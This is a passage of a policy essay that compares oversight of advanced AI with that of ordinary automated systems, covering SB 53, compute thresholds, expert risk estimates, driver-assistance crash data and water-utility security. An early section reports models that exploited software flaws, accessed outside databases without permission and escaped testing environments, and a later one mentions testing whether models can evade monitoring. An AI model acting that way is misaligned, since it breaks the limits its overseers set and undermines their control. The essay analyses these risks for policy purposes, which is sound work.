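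California may soon change this. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state also recently passed a law creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models.

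### Why advanced systems might deserve more oversight

An ordinary system can usually do harm only through the decisions its owners have connected it to. Universal Credit's software, for example, can miscalculate a benefit but can't write a computer virus. A general-purpose model can write software, explain chemistry and act on the internet, and nobody can list in advance everything people will use it for. Greater capability therefore raises the upper limit on the damage a model could do, even if it also makes everyday mistakes rarer.

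Some of these dangers are no longer just theoretical. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The Governor of California cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help amateurs make biological weapons. None of this amounted to a catastrophe, but it makes the possibility of one more plausible.

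The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, covers dangers ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control over AI. It supports taking those dangers seriously, but it deals only with general-purpose AI, so it doesn't compare them with the harm from benefit software.

Existing law is also a poor remedy for the worst failures. Danielle Johnson could challenge an irrational rule in court, and many of Robodebt's victims eventually got money back, but no court can reverse a pandemic. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company responsible could pay. This is a good reason to check for such dangers in advance.

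Supervision also requires fairly few resources, because few companies develop general-purpose models and a safeguard built into one model can protect everyone who uses it. Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will need, so a compute threshold can alert officials before a dangerous model exists.

Yet ordinary systems can also do harm on the scale that worries these lawmakers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each of the two MCAS crashes killed more than 150 people. Robodebt's unlawful debts exceeded US$1 billion, although they built up over several years and were not property damage. The case for extra oversight therefore depends on advanced systems threatening much greater harm than these failures caused, or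 making failures of this size much more likely.

### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 how much harm 24 types of AI risk might do by late 2030. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated the severity only of risks within their expertise, by dividing 100% among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

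The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks the experts considered most severe. The yearly figures spread each five-year probability evenly over the period. "With mitigations" means governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Over five years | Per year | Over five years, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4.7% | 12% |
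| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 3.9% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 2.7% | at least 5% |

These figures support watching advanced systems. Dangerous capabilities include deception, weapons development and self-copying, and a benefit formula has none of these. Discrimination, a common complaint about hiring and lending scores, is not among the top five risks. The experts assigned the most responsibility for reducing nearly all the risks to developers of general-purpose models, and almost as much to governments and regulators. Some argued that preventing harm at the source works better than leaving prevention to users.

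The probabilities need more caution. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, this would imply about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The researchers warn against combining the figures this way, because the same event could count under several risks and catastrophes are probably correlated. Still, giving every risk at least a 5% chance may mean that the experts found it hard to express very small probabilities or interpreted "catastrophic" loosely.

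The survey also does not separate advanced systems from ordinary ones. A company could use quite simple software to concentrate power, and a basic ranking formula can spread false information. The survey's top two risks are the best evidence for the tail-risk argument because they depend most clearly on advanced capabilities.

### The break-even point

The invented System B, which has a small yearly chance, p, of causing a $100 billion disaster, matches System A's $20 million of yearly harm when:

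p × $100 billion = $20 million

p = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

A yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 comes to about 0.1% over five years. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, and $100 billion was one of their thresholds for a catastrophe. Even if their estimate is 200 times too high, B's expected harm is still slightly higher than A's. Someone very sceptical of these experts could therefore still want B watched more closely.

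But the experts were judging AI worldwide, and A is a single program. It would be fairer to compare B with all the ordinary systems that do similar harm.

| Systems like A | Combined harm per year | B's break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50 | $1 billion | 1 in 100 |
| 250 | $5 billion | 1 in 20 |

At a probability of 4.7% a year, or about 1 in 21, B's expected annual harm is $4.7 billion, as much as about 235 systems like A. Robodebt raised about A$380 million a year in unlawful debts. If all of that counts as harm, Robodebt alone did more than ten times the harm expected from A. Thousands of agencies, banks and employers use automated decisions. Nobody has added up the harm, but it could plausibly reach several billion dollars a year. The tail-risk argument still holds if the experts' estimate is far too high and we compare B with one program, but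 not if we compare it with all the world's ordinary systems combined.

The assumed size of the disaster matters just as much. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, a million deaths count as $10 trillion, or 100 times B's assumed loss. The break-even chance against 250 systems like A then falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different types of harm may not be equivalent. Two experts could give the same answer even if one pictured a $100 billion loss and the other a million deaths.

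### Where an extra dollar does most good

Saeri and colleagues report that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Doing so would waste effort if the greatest harm were also the hardest to reduce.

Suppose a regulator has $1 million to spend on supervising one of three systems. A and B are as before, with B's chance of disaster at 1 in 5,000. C is a hospital booking program with a 1 in 20 chance each year of a breakdown that would cost $100 million, so its expected harm is $5 million a year.

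| System | Expected harm per year | What $1 million achieves | Expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 10% fewer errors | $2 million |
| B | $20 million | 5% lower chance of disaster | $1 million |
| C | $5 million | 80% lower chance of breakdown, thanks to a backup | $4 million |

The regulator should spend the money on C, although harm from A is the most likely and harm from B would be the largest. That leaves C with only $1 million of expected harm, so the regulator should spend the next million on A. A regulator who always chose the most frightening system, or the one with the most complaints, would do less good.

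B's chance of disaster is still uncertain. If it were 1 in 1,000, the same 5% reduction would remove $5 million of expected harm, and B would come first. B overtakes C when the chance rises above 1 in 1,250. The regulator also has to know how much supervision would reduce that chance, which may be even harder to estimate than the chance itself.

The 160 people recommended for supervising general-purpose models at the EU's AI Office would cost $24 million a year at $150,000 each. That spending would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.024 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,200. If the probability were 1 in 100 without supervision, a relative reduction of only 2.4% would be enough. If it were 1 in 5,000, even eliminating the risk would not cover the cost. These estimates exclude developers' compliance costs and any benefit from preventing smaller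 harms.

### Probabilities nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard predictive AI as more harmful today, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and nobody can tell whether one who says 1% is better than one who says 0.01%, because the event is too rare to test either.

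Disagreement among forecasters supports thresholds based on computing power. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the typical AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months without resolving the difference. Saeri and colleagues cite other estimates, which put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

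Multiplying probability by harm can also become meaningless for very large disasters. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is an expected 80,000 deaths, more than any ordinary system in this comparison has caused. Someone could use the same method to justify almost any spending by imagining a large enough disaster, even with no evidence that it could happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against policies that make sense only if a particular probability estimate is right, such as a ban on developing new models. It doesn't justify treating the probability as zero, and it applies less to a $100 billion cyberattack than to extinction, because past cyberattacks provide some evidence of how likely such an attack is. They favour policies that would help across a wide range of estimates.

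Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later decisions. If the right ranking of A and B depends on whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, information about B is worth some money even before anyone knows which figure is correct. But the argument applies equally to ordinary systems, because a public body that had to publish its error rates and tests would also give regulators evidence they lack.

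### Powerful models below the threshold

Even if advanced AI is very dangerous, compute thresholds could fail to identify the dangerous systems. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Smaller models have often outperformed much larger ones because their developers had better data or methods. A model can also perform better if it spends longer on each answer, which doesn't add to its count of training operations.

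Recent disclosures strengthen her case. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. In many cases it used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post. The post adds that the count includes reinforcement learning.

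Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are not frontier models under SB 53, so Anthropic does not have to publish the law's transparency reports for them, however capable they are. The company probably still falls under the law, because the word "most" allows for some larger models. A commenter on the forum guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers many more Claude models.

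Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

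These comparisons illustrate a danger that compute thresholds share, though they do not directly refute SB 53's threshold, because loss is not the same as compute and the law counts reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit based only on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could bring safety problems of its own. Likewise, a developer that wants to avoid SB 53 could stop just short of 10²⁶ operations and look for improvements that the law doesn't count.

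More compute can also add little capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A compute threshold could therefore place the same duties on an inefficient model as on a much more capable one.

Fixed thresholds go out of date in two ways. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more developers will cross them as computing gets cheaper. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The LessWrong commenter guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If that happened every year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations in the first year would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in the fourth, which is below even the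 EU's threshold.

American politicians are already arguing about where to set the threshold. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, or 100 times the proposed threshold. The gap appears much smaller for most Claude models in Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks's remarks. A 10²⁵ threshold would still burden small companies, but one just below 10²⁷ would miss some of the most capable models in use.

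### What compute thresholds measure

A compute threshold does not measure apparent intelligence. Users can't see how many operations went into a model, and a cheap companion chatbot can seem more human than a far more capable system. SB 53 doesn't cover such a chatbot if its underlying model is small enough, but it does cover powerful models that a company uses only internally. This is evidence against the critics' account of these laws, although public excitement about AI may have helped persuade legislators to act at all.

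Training compute is a rough measure of capability. Among models trained at about the same time with similar methods, those that used more compute usually perform better. The relationship is much weaker among models from different companies, and weaker still among models from different years.

Compute is a poorer guide to danger than to capability, because danger also depends on a model's training data, its safeguards and who can use it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialist model could help somebody design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data, so it would omit these specialist models.

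Politics also influenced what the thresholds cover. To satisfy opponents of SB 53, legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from its coverage, according to the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis. Revenue is a reasonable test of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to what the company's model could do. Legislators knew that the law might miss dangerous models. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

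Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, argued in a 2024 paper that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what precautions to require. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it cheaply before training, and because reducing it usually means accepting a weaker model. The EU's approach is fairly close to this, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add smaller models. California's threshold is more rigid because only the Legislature can change the definitions. The state's technology department must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

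Others want to measure capability directly. A proposed California measure described by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) would have a new commission define a capability threshold and combine it with tests of a company's size. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes combining tests of a finished model's capabilities with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI. These tests would track danger more closely than a count of operations, but they cost more, and nobody can run them until the model is built.

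## Driver assistance and driverless cars compared

Driver assistance and driverless systems are easier to compare than a chatbot and a benefit formula, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains how governments treat them. Both systems steer and brake on American roads, both can injure people in the same ways, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees both. Driverless cars seem more intelligent because they drive without human help. If apparent intelligence attracts oversight, they should get more oversight than their safety record warrants.

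NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses the car industry's scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) are Level 2 systems. A Level 4 system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as within a particular city, and the people inside are only passengers. Waymo runs the best-known Level 4 taxi service.

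Level 2 systems vary in complexity. FSD relies on large neural networks, while a basic system only keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The comparison therefore tests whether systems that appear more independent get more oversight, and only indirectly whether officials overlook simple software.

### Permits, reports and recalls

| | Level 2 driver assistance | Level 4 driverless cars |
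|---|---|---|
| State permits in California | None | Permits to test, to deploy and to carry paying passengers |
| Crashes the company must report to NHTSA | Those involving a death, a hospital trip, an airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist who is hit | The same, plus tow-aways and most crashes with property damage |
| Traffic violations in California | Police ticket the driver | Since July 2026, police can send the company a notice |
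| Recalls for safety defects | Yes | Yes |

The Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021, requires these crash reports. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report the more serious crashes. They report lesser driverless crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car hit something. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

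The 2025 version relaxed the rules for both technologies. It ended a one-day reporting deadline, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and added the $1,000 threshold for minor driverless crashes. Level 2 manufacturers no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed, one of the original triggers listed in the National Law Review.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to go further and stop requiring any Level 2 reports. NHTSA refused in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), because these reports had informed "numerous" investigations. It also plans to turn the reporting order, which expires in 2028, into a permanent regulation.

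The federal regulator NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Electrek, a trade news site, reports that an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility covers 3.2 million vehicles. By contrast, a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones concerns only about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

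However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, criticises NHTSA's record on Level 2. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, it blames "inaction" by NHTSA and its parent department for the lack of standards on what data these cars must record. Without that data, investigators struggle to find defects.

### The Cruise and Autopilot cases

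In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, and General Motors abandoned robotaxis the following year.

NHTSA's main Autopilot investigation began in August 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and ended in April 2024. The agency examined 956 crashes, according to InsideEVs, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023 but kept selling cars with Autopilot throughout the investigation, and there was no Autopilot permit for California to suspend.

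The contrast seems to support the critics, but California also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, so the suspension punished concealment as well as the crash. Cruise had also driven only roughly five million driverless miles, while Tesla owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot. Cruise's one serious injury could therefore be a worse record per mile than Autopilot's 13 fatal crashes.

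Publicity is more clearly unequal. The NTSB investigated a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old child and caused minor injuries. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* identified nine fatal crashes that local media had covered as ordinary accidents. Tesla's reports to NHTSA listed driver assistance as engaged in all nine. Every news outlet that covered the one in Moraine, Ohio, called the car "a sedan". Databases built from news reports would miss such cases because the coverage didn't attribute them to automation.

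Electrek looked specifically for overlooked crashes, so its list cannot show how common they are. A system that was on during a crash also did not necessarily cause it. Tesla makes the cause harder to establish by redacting the written account in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

### Why the crash totals mislead

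Neither crash reports nor deaths allow a fair comparison between driver assistance and driverless cars. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and 3,704 on Level 2 driver assistance, which would make driverless cars look more dangerous. Deaths suggest the opposite, as *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports no fatal Level 4 crash in federal data between July 2021 and December 2024.

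Part of the difference comes from the reporting rules, because about 2,615 of the expected driverless reports concern lesser crashes that Level 2 manufacturers don't have to report. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) examined 1,493 crashes for NHTSA and found that the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of those where the system was engaged. In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was the one in front 97% of the time.

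Even apparently objective signs of a crash's severity, such as tows and injuries, can mislead. Operators tow a driverless car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure.

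Level 2 crashes are also harder for manufacturers to detect. Most of these cars are privately owned, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never hear about a crash. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of Level 2 reports, partly because its cars send the company a lot of data. A manufacturer whose cars transmit no data could look safer because it learns of fewer crashes.

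The most serious gap is mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research group that insurers fund, wrote to NHTSA asking it to require monthly mileage figures. NHTSA declined, describing the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

Mileage alone would not be enough to compare the safety of the two systems, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. In this invented example, driver assistance is 20% worse than a human on both types of road, and the driverless car is twice as safe as a human.

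| | Human driver | Driver assistance | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million freeway miles | 1.0 | 1.2 | not used there |
| Crashes per million city miles | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of miles on freeways | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 2.5 | 1.56 | 2.0 |

Driver assistance has the best overall figure only because people use it mostly on the safest roads. Anyone who compares Autopilot's highway miles with the national average for all roads overlooks this.

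### Waymo's record per mile

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities and years, excluding freeways. They read accounts of 977 incidents involving several companies and discarded about a quarter, including those on private property. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22% met this standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

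That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

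The researchers' judgments were subjective, but only large errors would reverse the result. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to dismiss about 139 genuine ones. Research by Waymo's own staff in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles, also found large reductions, especially in collisions at intersections.

The absence of deaths is weaker evidence. US road crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 50 million miles, and the chance of none is e^−0.6, or 55%. A later death count could instead overstate the danger. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco killed a man when it hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo that was not at fault.

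No study of similar quality exists for Level 2, because few manufacturers publish mileage and drivers choose when to switch the system on. Level 2 probably does more total harm than driverless cars, since carmakers offered it in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. Nobody knows whether it does more harm per mile, or whether the same drivers would do less harm without it.

### The human at the wheel

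Lawmakers may treat Level 2 more lightly simply because a human is legally responsible for the driving. The carmakers' association argues against requiring crash reports for any system whose driver must stay attentive and in control. NHTSA similarly says driverless vehicles warrant a "greater degree of oversight" because the automation has more control.

The legal boundary between driver assistance and driverless cars depends on whether a human is responsible for the driving, not on how intelligent the system seems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving can drive across a city and seems far more intelligent than a basic lane-keeping system, but both are subject to the same reporting rules because both need a supervising driver.

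Courts and prosecutors apply the same idea. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its operator was looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

But legal responsibility only prevents crashes if people supervise, and automation bias, the tendency to check a machine less when it seems competent, makes them less likely to do so. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this bias in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to events that needed a response. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% of those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about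 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

Trent Victor and colleagues found a similar problem in real cars in 2018. Drivers on a test track supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, which a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected.

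A name can also make a system seem more competent. In 2019 IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers on Level 2 systems, giving them only the product names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the four other names. California has banned misleading names for driver assistance since 2023.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

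NHTSA found the same problem on public roads when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but failed to brake or steer in time. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's method of keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

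These figures have no control group, and drivers without automation also crash through inattention. But the figures undermine the assumption that a legal duty to watch the road is enough of a safeguard. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would correct MCAS within seconds.

Tesla's recall was a software update that added warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. By January 2026 it had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 affected cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Such high coverage is little evidence that the update worked. Within months of the recall, NHTSA knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency's testers obscured the driver-monitoring camera, they found that the update had not changed when the warnings began. NHTSA opened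 a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

### When a better machine is more dangerous

With driver assistance, a crash usually requires two failures, one by the machine and one by the person watching it:

Crashes per mile = machine errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

The figures below are invented, and they assume that every missed error causes a crash.

| System | Machine makes an error every | Driver misses | A crash happens every |
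|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy assistance | 100 miles | 0.1% of errors | 100,000 miles |
| Impressive assistance | 10,000 miles | 20% of errors | 50,000 miles |
| Driverless car | 1,000,000 miles | 100% of errors | 1,000,000 miles |

The impressive system makes one-hundredth as many errors as the clumsy one but crashes twice as often, because its driver has stopped paying close attention. Improving the machine reduces crashes only if its errors fall faster than the driver's vigilance. The driverless car is safest in this comparison, but only because it makes so few errors.

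This complicates the critics' claim because, in cars, apparent competence can raise regulators' attention while lowering users' vigilance, and the two effects don't cancel out. A driverless car that seems competent needs a permit. An impressive Level 2 system makes its driver less careful, but the legal requirements for it stay the same because a human is still nominally in charge. Regulators who responded by focusing on the simplest systems would miss this danger, since drivers are reminded to watch a lane-keeping system when it is clumsy.

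### Beyond cars

Other industries also rely on a human to check the machine. Both Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules on automated decisions can stop applying when a human does so. An experiment with recruiters suggests that these checks may weaken as software improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. He reported in a 2022 paper that recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort.

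Supervision may be even weaker in an office than in a car. An inattentive driver risks their own life and learns of a mistake at once, while a caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal bears none of the harm and may never hear about it, because the file looks just like one for a correct refusal. The effect may not be the same size in both settings, though, since a caseworker may have several minutes to decide and a driver has only seconds.

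The comparison is much less useful for explaining why officials neglect welfare software. A national agency can demand crash data and order recalls for both car technologies, but welfare software has no such regulator, no matter how intelligent it seems. Most of the Level 2 evidence also comes from one famous company.

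## How well ordinary automated systems are secured

Nobody broke into Robodebt, Horizon or MCAS, which all did their harm while their rightful owners were running them. The critics' fourth premise concerns a different danger, that outsiders will tamper with ordinary systems because those systems get too little attention. Officials have plenty of evidence that such systems are poorly secured, but it is much harder to show that neglect is the cause.

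Security means protection against people who break in, steal data or tamper with a system, while safety, in the narrow sense used here, means protection against malfunction. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) describes a failure of each kind. In October 2023 a criminal gang attacked the British Library, shut down most of its online systems and stole, encrypted or destroyed its data. In 2024, without any attack, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of British services and cost the economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion. The remedies can conflict, because owners who install every update immediately close security holes quickly but are all hit together by a bad update.

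### Water systems in July 2026

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs equipment by fixed rules, such as starting a pump when the water in a tank falls below two metres. Utilities used to keep such equipment off the internet. Hinchman (2026), a director at GAO, told Congress in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that many utilities have since connected it so that staff can run pumps remotely, which also makes it easier for attackers to reach.

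In July 2026 attackers locked staff out of controllers at American water systems. CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, reported at the end of the month that some utilities had told residents to boil their water and some had needed to run equipment by hand. The attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA later counted more than 100 targeted systems and said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. The attacks are therefore better evidence of how easily outsiders could get in than of serious harm.

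Some utilities may not have known they were at risk. CISA warned even those with mature security to check for cellular modems that a supplier or contractor had installed without recording them. The problem also affected more than one manufacturer's equipment. Censys' *CISA Alert* reports that the agency named equipment from Rockwell Automation, Siemens and Schneider Electric.

Inspectors had found weaknesses well before the attacks. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. He found critical or high-risk security flaws in 97 of them (about 9%), which together serve about 26.6 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). The EPA also announced in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of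 the water security law. The 9% figure is the better guide to how common serious flaws are, because a violation can be a missing document and inspectors may choose utilities they already suspect. But it covers only large utilities, which can best afford specialists.

CISA's regional staff told GAO that many utilities don't take basic precautions such as changing default passwords, though nobody seems to have published the percentage. Flaws in the equipment itself can be harder to fix. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports a security vendor's study, which also found hundreds of water controllers open to the internet. The 42% is a share of known flaws, not of installed devices, and the vendor has an interest in alarming its customers.

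### Old government software and household devices

American and British auditors have found similar problems in government offices. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 federal agencies which old systems they most needed to replace, and picked the worst 11 of the 69 they named. These were 23 to 60 years old. Seven had known security flaws, and four ran on hardware or software that no supplier still supported. The EPA, which is responsible for the security of the water industry, owns one of the 11 and cannot repair its flaws without modernising it.

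In March 2024 British government departments reported at least 228 such "legacy" systems, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). They rated 63 as highly likely to fail or suffer an attack with serious effects, and had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that 28% of government technology is legacy. It has given up on making every government organisation resilient to known methods of attack by 2030.

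An attack on this kind of everyday computing can do more harm than the water attacks did. In June 2024, an attack on a company that tests blood for London hospitals led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

Attackers can use hijacked household devices to harm people other than the owners. In September 2024 the FBI and allied agencies said that a Chinese company controlled a network of more than 260,000 hijacked devices, including home routers and cameras. Attackers use such networks to hide where an attack comes from. The owner of a hijacked router may not notice or lose anything.

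These figures show that many ordinary systems have weak security. They are not a reliable measure of how common weak security is across all ordinary systems, because the auditors looked mainly at old or important ones. A bank's newer software may be much better protected.

### What AI developers have to protect

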